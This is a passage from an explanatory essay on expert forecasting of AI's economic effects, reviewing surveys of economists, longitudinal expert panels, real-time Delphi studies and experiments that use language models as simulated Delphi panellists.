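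False precision usually gets worse with more rounds, because a narrower range looks like a more exact forecast and because people become more confident when they agree, as the students in Zurich did. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates false precision with a die. Suppose you know that one face has a star and two do not, and you can't see the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Someone who reports the midpoint, about 42%, gives a precise-looking number that hides how little they know about the die.

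Forecasts about AI are easily mistaken for findings. AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, but it had been 2164 in a survey a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a question alone can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years. Quoting 2116 as a finding ignores both the change between surveys and the effect of wording. Averaging the two sides in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would be as misleading as it was for the split productivity panel. The ordinary average of their figures, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%.

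Correcting false precision depends more on the questions and the report than on the number of rounds. In two of his experiments, Dalkey asked students for their quartiles as well as a best guess. When he combined these personal ranges, the distribution was on average three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses. The interquartile range of a panel's medians may therefore capture only a fraction of the uncertainty panellists would report if asked. In one of the two experiments, feedback then improved the median on 10 of 20 questions and worsened it on one. This was the best result in the series, but the experiment had no comparison group.

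The productivity panel's facilitator already collects 10th and 90th percentiles and should publish them along with the ranges from the first and last rounds. If the panellists' medians end up between 1.7% and 2.1% but most panellists still give growth above 4% a one-in-ten chance, the headline should include that chance too.

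## A single-round alternative: the 2026 survey of economists

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected percentiles for published statistics, conditional forecasts and written reasons, much the same material as the invented productivity panel would collect. They never showed respondents one another's answers, so each group's median summarizes independent answers, like the first-round median in a Delphi study.

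The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 finished. Removing those who did not meet the entry criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts, about half from industry and half from policy organisations. Another 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, and there were $500 prizes for the best written reasons, but nobody earned anything for accuracy.

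Respondents first gave the probability that an expert panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can |
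| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Years of research take months or days | Robots can help in any home or factory |

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. The scenarios leave out adoption, so respondents who expect firms to adopt very capable systems slowly have to account for that in their economic forecasts.

Respondents then forecast each economic statistic for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then for each scenario. They gave a median for every forecast. For some statistics, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario.

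Karger and colleagues checked the answers for contradictions, such as scenario probabilities that did not add up to 100%, and invited respondents whose answers contained them to revise. Those respondents saw only their own answers, so the process corrected errors but did not provide controlled feedback. The revisions made little difference to the group results.

### What economists expect

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table shows their median economic forecasts. Growth is the average annual rate over the five years up to each date. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

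| | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

It may seem odd that economists expect AI to improve so much while growth hardly changes. The conditional forecasts explain it. For 2030, the median growth forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives

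0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

which is almost exactly the 2.5% that economists gave overall. (Medians don't have to combine this neatly.) Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, would raise the result by only about 0.14 points.

In their written reasons, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also cited ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, their 2.5% forecast was higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for comparison.

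In the rapid scenario, US GDP would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion implied by the overall forecast, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for the public.

The participation forecasts are harder to explain. Economists expect participation of only 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progresses slowly. Karger and colleagues call the expected decline consistent with demographic shifts, but the Congressional Budget Office, which also accounts for an ageing population, projects 62.1% in the late 2040s. Either the economists foresee some other cause of decline, or many of them simply extended the downward trend of the past 20 years.

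The headline figure of 10 million lost jobs counts people who leave the labour force. Karger and colleagues multiplied the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 by about 270 million adults to get 11 million people, then rounded down. The figure leaves out people who lose a job and keep looking for another, so it is not an estimate of lost jobs. Karger and colleagues also warn that worlds with fast and slow AI would probably differ in other ways.

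Economists expect unemployment to be 5% in both 2030 and 2050 overall, and 6% in both years if AI progresses rapidly. Together with the participation forecasts, this means they expect most people displaced by AI to find other work or stop looking for it.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, and compared the answers with an established measure of exposure to language models. They found no relationship, which supports the ILO's warning against reading its exposure index as a forecast.

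The economists distinguished between a policy's likely effects and their own support for it more clearly than Gordon and Helmer's automation panel had. They expected a government job guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five proposals, yet only 13.7% supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Economists preferred retraining, which 71.8% supported.

### How wide the ranges are

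Karger and colleagues summarised uncertainty in two ways. One gives a typical economist's range, from the median of all respondents' 10th percentiles to the median of their 90th percentiles. With rapid progress, that range for growth in 2050 is 1.0% to 7.0%.

The other pools the forecasts. The researchers fit a probability curve to each person's percentiles and average the curves, so the result reflects both disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty. For growth in 2030, the middle 80% of the pooled curve runs from 0.7% to 4.6% overall, a width of 3.8 points, and from 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress, a width of 5.2 points. For participation in 2030, the width grows from 8.3 points overall to 11.3 with rapid progress.

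With rapid progress, the pooled range for labor force participation in 2050 is 44.8% to 64.7%. The top is above today's rate, and the bottom would mean tens of millions of people leaving the work force. The pooled forecasts of the wealth share in 2050 have a standard deviation of 6.4 points overall and 7.6 with rapid progress.

The institute's summary presents the typical economist's ranges as economists' 80% credible intervals. The pooled ranges are better for planning for the rapid scenario. The typical economist puts the 90th percentile for growth in 2050 at 7.0%, compared with 8.4% in the pooled curve.

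### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham had compared published forecasts and concluded that experts disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and less about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this conclusion by dividing up the variance of the pooled forecasts.

They start with two curves fitted to each person's forecasts, one for the overall forecast and one for the rapid scenario. From these and the probability the person gave to rapid progress, they calculate what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. This step fails when the overall range is too narrow to contain the rapid forecast at its stated probability. They drop those cases, which made up 7% of economists' forecasts for growth in 2030.

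Next they split the total variance into the variance within each scenario and the variance due to differences between the scenarios' average outcomes. They then divide each part into people's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people.

They illustrate this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8.0% if it happens and 2.0% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6.0% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.6 without. The table compares the invented forecasters' results with those for the real economists, as shares of total variance.

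| Source of variance | A and B | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome in a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

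The economists disagree mainly about what would follow from rapid or slower AI progress, whereas A and B disagree mainly about how likely rapid progress is. In the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about outcomes within each scenario accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about how likely each scenario is. Most of the variance, however, comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts.

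The last row depends heavily on how much the scenarios matter. It equals

(average outcome with rapid progress − average outcome without)² × variance of people's probabilities

For A and B, the averages are 7.6% and 2.24%, a gap of 5.36 points, and the probabilities of 40% and 10% have a variance of 0.0225. The difference in probabilities therefore contributes 5.36² × 0.0225 = 0.65, or 11% of their total variance of 6.05. For the real economists, the published shares imply a gap between the scenarios of only about one percentage point. If they had expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same spread of probabilities would have contributed 100 times as much variance, which is more than their disagreement about outcomes contributes now.

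The finding holds for these economists, but partly because they share the belief that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. Cunningham's comparison included modellers who expect explosive growth, and for them the pace of AI matters a great deal, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Karger and colleagues point to another weakness. Each scenario combines coding, research and robotics, so two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may imagine different AI capabilities, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small because most respondents who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

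Combining slow and moderate progress creates a similar problem. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more, but the calculation treats this as disagreement within one scenario. Growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, however, and a rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that separating them would move less than 2% of the total variance to the last row, too little to reverse the result.

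### The chart on the screen

The survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on the data too strongly. The overall growth forecast of 2.5% was close to the recent average of 2.4%, which is consistent with anchoring.

It is also what one would expect from economists who had thought about it and concluded that growth rarely changes much. Several wrote that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. A respondent could have made this historical argument without seeing a chart, though a reader who believes AI will break with history may consider it the same mistake.

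The participation forecasts are better evidence of anchoring than the growth forecasts, because economists followed the line on the chart rather than the official projection. Their growth forecasts were more optimistic than those of most official forecasters. Anchoring would also distort forecasts most in the rapid scenario, which has no relevant history, yet respondents saw the same historical data for it.

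A displayed figure can also be wrong. Another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute showed respondents an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours. A later revision of the paper behind that estimate gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%.

Removing the data might not help, since people would then rely on the growth rate they remembered, which some would get wrong. Karger and colleagues could have measured the effect by hiding the chart from a random half of the 401 members of the public. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the caution in these forecasts came from seeing the data.

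### The 97% who did not finish

Only 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey; the eight hours of work evidently deterred most of them. The true response rate is probably a little higher, because some of those contacted would not have met the entry criteria.

The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and less often cited than those contacted, and a larger share worked in Europe. 35% were in North America, compared with 55% of the sampling frame. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from underrepresented experience levels and continents, the growth forecasts fell slightly and the participation forecasts became noticeably more extreme.

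Reweighting assumes that the senior Americans who answered think like those who didn't, so it can't correct for AI sceptics being less willing to take part. The institute's summary refers to "69 leading economists", but only two came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit, and 37% had published in one of the discipline's top five journals.

### What another round might add

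Feedback could narrow these forecasts only by reducing disagreement among the economists, which accounts for about 16% of the variance for growth in 2030. If they agreed completely but each remained just as unsure, the standard deviation would fall by about 9%, from 1.49 points to 1.37. For participation in 2050, where disagreement accounts for a much larger share of the variance, it would fall by about 22%.

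The question most worth returning to the economists in a second round is labor force participation under rapid AI progress. A quarter of them expect a rate of 50% or less in 2050, and another quarter expect 60% or more. The gap between 50% and 60% is 27 million people, based on today's adult population. The first group may think that displaced workers will stop looking for work, while the second may think that new jobs will appear. The two groups may also have imagined robots with different abilities. A facilitator could show everyone both groups' reasons and ask which assumption they reject.

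AI experts should be part of the exchange. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly was 5.3%, compared with the economists' 3.5%, and a quarter of them expected at least 10%. According to the institute's summary, respondents with the highest forecasts gave reasons including scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh ageing and political trouble. The survey didn't require economists who expect slow adoption to answer that argument, or the people who made it to explain how firms would use the breakthroughs so quickly.

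Further rounds with feedback would make the forecasts less independent, though publishing the first-round forecasts alongside the later ones would avoid most of that loss. The experiments on feedback give only modest grounds for expecting it to improve accuracy.

Delays and dropouts are harder to avoid. A two-hour second round would cost only $200 per expert, but it would extend a survey that already took more than four months, while AI kept changing. If 23% of the economists dropped out, as happened between the first two waves of a comparable study, 53 would remain. A second round limited to the rapid scenario in 2050 seems worth the delay and dropouts, but repeating all eight hours does not.

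### Asking the same people again

The comparable study is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which displayed the outdated figure for work hours. It has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025, with plans to continue for at least three years. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey in the first three waves were computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

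Each wave has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus rewards for accuracy. Despite the short surveys, some experts dropped out, mostly early on. Expert completions fell 23% after the first wave and 4% after the second. To widen recruitment and offset the tendency to nominate like-minded colleagues, the researchers asked invited experts to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

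Members do not see each other's answers before they respond to a new question. Once the researchers publish the results, members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's and read quoted arguments from both sides. Later, they will be able to see who was more accurate. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat some questions each year, so a member answering for the second time may have read all of this.

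That makes the project resemble a very slow Delphi study, with a year between rounds, voluntary reading instead of a feedback sheet, and no stopping rule. If answers change, the cause may be the feedback or the year's news. The first repeat came in the eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported in June.

Experts were asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid description in 2030, and their average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues report this as the average expert giving rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid.

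In February 2026, the panel answered a shortened version of the economists' survey. Karger and colleagues compare the results, and the table gives the medians for economists in each survey.

| | Economists' survey | Longitudinal panel, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2030, rapid AI | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
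| GDP growth, 2050, rapid AI | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Participation, 2050, rapid AI | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the survey's respondents did, yet both groups forecast the same growth for 2030. The difference in the first row could reflect a different sample or a few more months of AI progress. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so their similar forecasts for 2030 are some reassurance about the 3% response rate. The reassurance is limited because both groups consist of economists willing to fill in long questionnaires about AI.

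The panel also included 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the economists' survey. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected growth of 5.0% in 2030, compared with the economists' 3.0%. This fits the finding that experts differ over AI's economic effects even when they assume the same technology.

The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, provides more recent growth forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

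For emerging and developing economies, the median forecast was growth of close to 6%, compared with actual growth of 4.4% in 2025. Their expected gain was about half that of rich countries. Some respondents argued that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the route by which poorer countries have moved workers into more productive jobs.

### The scenarios after a year of progress

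By December 2026, AI had passed parts of the slow scenario. In that scenario, models complete only half of day-long freelance jobs in 2030, but they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In 2025, the longitudinal panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis. Some sceptics had cited the prize's two-year waiting period, which may still delay the official scoring, but others had argued that current systems lacked the necessary creativity.

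Research in general is well short of the rapid scenario. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Physical work is further behind. In the moderate scenario, robotaxis can drive wherever people can. But in November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

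Many respondents had assumed something close to this uneven picture when they departed from the scenario descriptions. It makes the 38.6% chance that economists gave to slow progress look too high, at least for cognitive work. But ruling out slow progress and dividing its probability proportionally between the other two scenarios would raise their implied growth forecast for 2030 only from 2.5% to about 2.8%. Economists would have to change their minds about the effect of capable AI on the economy to expect much faster growth than that, and it will take years of productivity data to settle what that effect is.

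## Real-time Delphi and panels of simulated experts

A real-time Delphi runs continuously on a website instead of in rounds. Panellists log in, answer, and see the group's current average or median, the spread of answers, and the other panellists' anonymous reasons. They can return and change their answers as often as they like until the facilitator closes the site.

Murray Turoff described an online forerunner of real-time Delphi in 1972. Theodore Gordon, who had run RAND's 1964 panels with Helmer, set out the modern form with Adam Pease in 2006. Gordon also co-founded the Millennium Project, an international think tank, which used a real-time Delphi in 2015 to ask how technology would affect work by 2050.

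### The Millennium Project's panel

Daheim and Wintermann's 2016 analysis of the study, *2050*, reports that 298 people took part. The project's local branches chose them as leading thinkers in the field. Europe supplied 37% of the panel and North America 33%. Only 8% came from Asia-Pacific and 2% from Africa, although most of the world's workers live in those two regions. Universities supplied the largest share, 24%, followed by business, independent consultants and authors, and think tanks.

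By May 2015, the survey had received answers from over 200 experts in 50 countries, according to the Millennium Project's press release *The Nature of Work will Change or the World Faces Massive Unemployment* (2015). The organisation published the results in its *2015-16 State of the Future* report.

For the first question, panellists had to assume that social, political and economic systems would stay the same while technology and globalisation kept advancing, and then estimate what percentage of the world "could be unemployed" in four different years. Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050*, which quotes the original report, reports 279 responses. The average estimates were 11% for 2020, 16% for 2030, 20% for 2040 and 24% for 2050, compared with about 6% when the panel answered. Some panellists expected 50% or more by 2050.

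The 2020 forecast was much too high. The ILO estimated that world unemployment was below 7% that year, even with the pandemic. Panellists who knew more about AI and other technology were further off, with an average forecast of 14%. Daheim and Wintermann had noted that panellists with more expertise gave higher forecasts, which a reader in 2016 might have taken as a reason for alarm.

The question was also loosely worded. "Percent of the world" could mean percent of the labour force or of the whole population, and only about half the population is in the labour force. Anyone who answered 24% and meant the whole population was predicting that about half of all workers would have no job. "Could be" was unclear too, because one panellist might give a central estimate and another a plausible worst case.

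Later publicity made the forecast sound worse. The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), a draft of the final report, says "a growing body" of AI experts believe half the world could be unemployed by 2050, twice the panel's average. Yet in the first of its three scenarios, 1 billion of the 6 billion people in the work force, about 17%, are unemployed or in transition. The project presented the scenarios to further real-time panels and national workshops, and says it focuses on what to do rather than how many people will lose their jobs.

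### A closing date instead of a stopping rule

Without rounds, the facilitator has no obvious pair of results to compare when checking for stability, so a closing date replaces the stopping rule. A date announced at the start and kept works like a fixed number of rounds. But the software also lets the facilitator close the site whenever the answers seem good enough, so the facilitator may again be tempted to stop at a convenient moment.

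A better rule would be for the facilitator to use the website's records to compare answers two weeks apart, and close the site once few answers have changed. The comparison should include only panellists who logged in during those two weeks, because an unchanged answer from someone who never came back is not evidence of a settled opinion. The feedback available to panellists ranges from almost none, for those who answer on the first day and don't return, to hundreds of comments for those who arrive last.

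Any figure published from an open survey also reflects only the answers received by then. The Millennium Project reported in May 2015 that nearly half of participants considered a guaranteed income absolutely necessary or very important by 2050. Daheim and Wintermann later reported that 60% favoured an unconditional basic income. The figures may cover different answers, or opinion may have shifted as more people joined.

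Early answers can have a surprisingly large influence. Suppose panellists answer one after another, and each gives a weight of w to their own view and the rest to the average so far. If nobody returns, the first person's share of the final average of n answers is

(1 − w/2) × (1 − w/3) × … × (1 − w/n)

If everyone ignores the average, w is 1 and the first answer's share of the final average is 1/n, or 5% for the 20-person productivity panel. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the share is 25%. In that case, if the first productivity panellist says 4% and the other 19 privately expect 2%, the final average is 2.5%, compared with 2.1% if they had answered independently. With 279 people, moving halfway raises the first answer's share from 0.4% to nearly 7%.

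Panellists can undo this on a return visit only if they still remember and value their original views and have not come to think of the group's number as their own.

The remedy is to hide the group's figures until a panellist has answered, and to save that first answer. The saved answers then give an independent average, like the first round of an ordinary Delphi study. Von der Gracht and colleagues compared the two formats and found similar results, so the lack of rounds need not do much harm. But hiding the figures only works if they don't leak. If the Millennium Project's site was still open in May 2015, the last panellists could have read its warning of mass unemployment before answering.

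### The same questions put to simulated thinkers

Ten years later, *AI-Delphi* (Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) put an adapted version of the questionnaire to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023. The researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest famous people suited to a Delphi study on the future of work. The 18 they chose came from six fields and included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Thomas Piketty, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. ChatGPT then wrote a prompt describing each person's background, opinions and tone, and GPT-4 Turbo answered as that person.

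The panel ran for two rounds, a number fixed in advance. Between them, the model summarised the answers to each question, and each simulated panellist had to reconsider its answers in light of the summary. Nóbrega and colleagues moved the dates ten years later, from 2020–2050 to 2030–2060. The table lines up the average unemployment forecasts by their order in the questionnaire.

| | First date | Second | Third | Fourth |
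|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel (2020, 2030, 2040, 2050) | 11% | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| Simulated panel (2030, 2040, 2050, 2060), first round | 12.2% | 16.6% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| Simulated panel, second round | 11.6% | 17.4% | 21.9% | 25.7% |

The simulated panel's final forecasts are lower than the human panel's for the same calendar year, at 11.6% against 16% for 2030 and 21.9% against 24% for 2050. But the first-round averages are within about a point of the human ones if the dates are matched by order, the first with the first and so on. Both panels may have based their answers on the number of years ahead, and so given similar forecasts for "about five years from now". Or the model's training data may have included accounts of the original study, which was widely available online, and the model may have roughly repeated its numbers. Asking about 2033 and 2047 instead, or asking the model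 what the 2015 panel had said, would help show which explanation is right.

Nóbrega and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of forecasts as evidence that the panels agree. But the studies share only three dates, and both sets of forecasts rise. A panel that predicted unemployment of 1%, 2% and 3% for those dates would have correlated perfectly with the human averages.

The personas' individual answers varied little. In the first round, the simulated Musk and the simulated sociologists Anthony Giddens and Saskia Sassen gave the same forecasts for all four dates (11%, 15%, 18% and 20%). In the second round, every persona's forecast for 2050 was between 15% and 30%, whereas some of the human panellists had expected at least 50%.

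The standard deviation of the forecasts fell between rounds for every date, and by 25% for 2060. This shows closer agreement, although the researchers call it stability. Fourteen of the 18 simulated panellists changed at least one forecast, so the forecasts were not yet stable. In the second round, the researchers prompted them to make "any necessary revisions or adjustments", which may have encouraged unnecessary changes.

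The simulated panel also rated the proposed policy remedies for unemployment higher than the human panel did. On a five-point scale, its ratings were 3.60 for likelihood and 3.57 for effectiveness, compared with 2.79 and 3.17 from the human panel. The two panels ranked the remedies in a similar order. Among the 13 remedies with published ratings, the simulated panel rated doubling national research budgets "by 2020" as the most effective. That deadline had already passed, though the model may not have seen that wording.

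Nóbrega and colleagues tested one persona against the real person. In a separate experiment on higher education, the Brazilian academic Nelson Maculan Filho reviewed the answers the model gave in his name and agreed with about 85% of them. This is one person's judgement, and he made it while looking at the model's answers. Having him answer the questionnaire first would have been a harder test.

The simulated experts' unanimity in the education experiment is also a bad sign. All 15 rated it "probable", in both rounds, that technology and well-trained teachers would improve Brazilian universities. All 15 also rated it "probable" that technology and ill-prepared teachers would make the universities worse.

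Using real names also creates a risk of misattribution. The simulated Acemoglu raised its forecast of world unemployment in 2060 from 18% to 30% after the feedback. The real Acemoglu is known for a much more modest estimate of AI's effects within ten years, but a careless reader could easily quote the 30% as his opinion. Nóbrega and colleagues recognise this danger and propose letting people contest how a model has portrayed them.

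### Twelve runs of one model

In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any question) to give each simulated panellist a random nationality, education, type of experience and specialism rather than a famous name. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, played every panellist and the facilitator.

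Bertolotti and Mari wrote the first open questions about the future of generative AI themselves. The simulated panellists gave short answers, which the facilitator model turned into statements for them to rate from 1 to 5. The facilitator model then used the average ratings to write new open questions. The number of questions kept growing, so a program compared their meanings and removed near-duplicates. The process always ran for five rounds and was not designed to reach consensus. It also did not account for how far the ratings differed, so disagreement had no special influence on later rounds.

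They ran each of four set-ups three times, with 5 or 15 panellists giving 5 or 15 responses each. Economic disparities came up in 11 of the 12 runs. The main argument was that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Poor countries would depend on open-source models, which might stay worse than commercial ones, and talented people, who were called "AI refugees" in one run, would leave for places with better technology and funding. Other answers were more hopeful about specialised applications in emerging economies, and one run produced a proposal for an international development fund.

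None of these results came with a date or a probability, so nobody can score them. They are also mostly about inequality between countries. Bertolotti and Mari sorted them into 14 topics, and employment is not one of them.

Researchers can rerun a study from scratch with a simulated panel, an advantage over a human panel, which would remember the first run. The repeats show which results are noise. With 15 panellists and 15 responses each, for example, ethics came up in only one of the three runs. But a result that appears in nearly every run shows only that the model produces it reliably. Bertolotti and Mari noticed that economic disparities or geopolitical tensions always came first, and could not tell whether their opening questions or the model's tendencies were responsible.

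Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence because the copies learned from the same text and make the same mistakes. The formula used earlier to choose the size of the productivity panel implies that if the correlation between panellists' errors is 0.9, averaging 15 estimates reduces the typical error by only about 5%. The 15 panellists are then equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for this study, but it may be high, because a random nationality in the prompt doesn't give a model experience of working in that country.

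The simulated panellists all lacked the same recent news because the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, more than a year before the experiment. They were mostly positive about AI, described slow adoption as the main problem, and never mentioned the risk of human extinction. Bertolotti and Mari attribute this partly to their constructive questions and suggest mixing different models in future.

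### When models review each other's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested mixing different AI models on 202 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The questions came from a tournament for AI forecasters that the website Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025. Groups of three models gave independent probabilities, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of these models.

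The researchers also varied the background information. For each question, they had a model condense comments from Metaculus into three separate pieces. In the "shared" condition every member of the group saw all three, and in the "split" condition each member saw a different one.

The score is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the group's median forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.693.

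| Models | Information | Before review | After review | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Same | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Same | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Only the groups of different models with shared information improved significantly. Their gain equals raising the probability assigned to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8% on every question. This result is fragile because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

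The contrast between mixed and identical groups is a little more convincing. With shared information, the mixed groups improved by 0.020 and the identical groups got worse by the same amount. That difference is about two and a half standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations. It fits the idea that reading the output of its own copies makes a model more confident without giving it a new point of view.

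The experiment could not show whether models benefit from pooling facts, because the background information did not significantly improve even their first forecasts. Human panels need feedback mainly to share such facts, as when a manager tells economists how long a project actually took.

### Short questions and ten-year forecasts

Results are mixed on how well language models forecast compared with people. Schneider and Schramm cite some studies in which models came close to human accuracy or exceeded it, and a public Metaculus tournament in which human experts were still well ahead. Those comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since.

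That a machine made a forecast is therefore not reason enough to dismiss it. But tournament questions like these resolve within months, and forecasting productivity growth to 2036 is a different kind of task.

One of the 2025 questions was whether new US claims for unemployment benefit would exceed 220,000 in the week ending 21 June. The background information included the latest weekly figure, 247,000, from three weeks earlier, so forecasters only had to judge whether claims would fall by about 11% in that time. Schneider and Schramm's prompt also reminded the models that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is sound advice for weekly claims, but in ten-year forecasts the panel mainly disagrees about whether AI will disrupt the status quo, and the latest productivity figure does little to settle that.

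Developers can also run a bot on hundreds of questions that resolve quickly, see where it was overconfident and change it before the next tournament. A ten-year forecast gives them one outcome, in 2037, when the model will be long obsolete. Testing a new model on old ten-year questions doesn't solve this, because its training data probably includes the outcomes.

Evidence from human forecasters supports the same conclusion. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Short-run accuracy still shows that a forecaster can handle probabilities and look up relevant data. The productivity panel's questions about 2027 and 2028 would allow a fair comparison between models and the human panellists, and the forecasts of a model that did well on them would deserve some extra weight.

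### Replacing panellists or summarising their reasons

A language model can also help the facilitator by reading hundreds of comments and drafting the feedback. This is much safer than replacing the panellists with simulated ones, because then nobody is there to notice a missing argument. If a summary leaves out a real panellist's argument, the original comment still exists and its author can complain. In the MIT study of AI risks, at least one panellist disputed a line in the AI-generated summary.

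In the two studies with simulated panels, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, summarised them and revised them in response to its own summary. A mistake could therefore remain through every step without being seen by anyone able to correct it.

Replacing human experts with a language model does the most harm on questions that depend on unwritten knowledge. A manager may know that a chatbot project failed because the sales staff quietly stopped using it, a fact the firm never published. A model told to answer as a manager can only draw on what managers have said in public, which is mostly about projects that went well. It may be more useful on questions that depend on published research, because its training data includes more of that research than any panellist has read.

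For the productivity panel, the facilitator could ask several different models for forecasts and show them on a separate, labelled line of the feedback sheet. The facilitator should leave these forecasts out of the panel's median, since anyone could move the median by adding more copies of a model. Panellists should see the model forecasts only after giving their own first answers. A model could also draft the summary of reasons and cite the comments behind each sentence, so that the two people checking the summary can find any comment the model left out.
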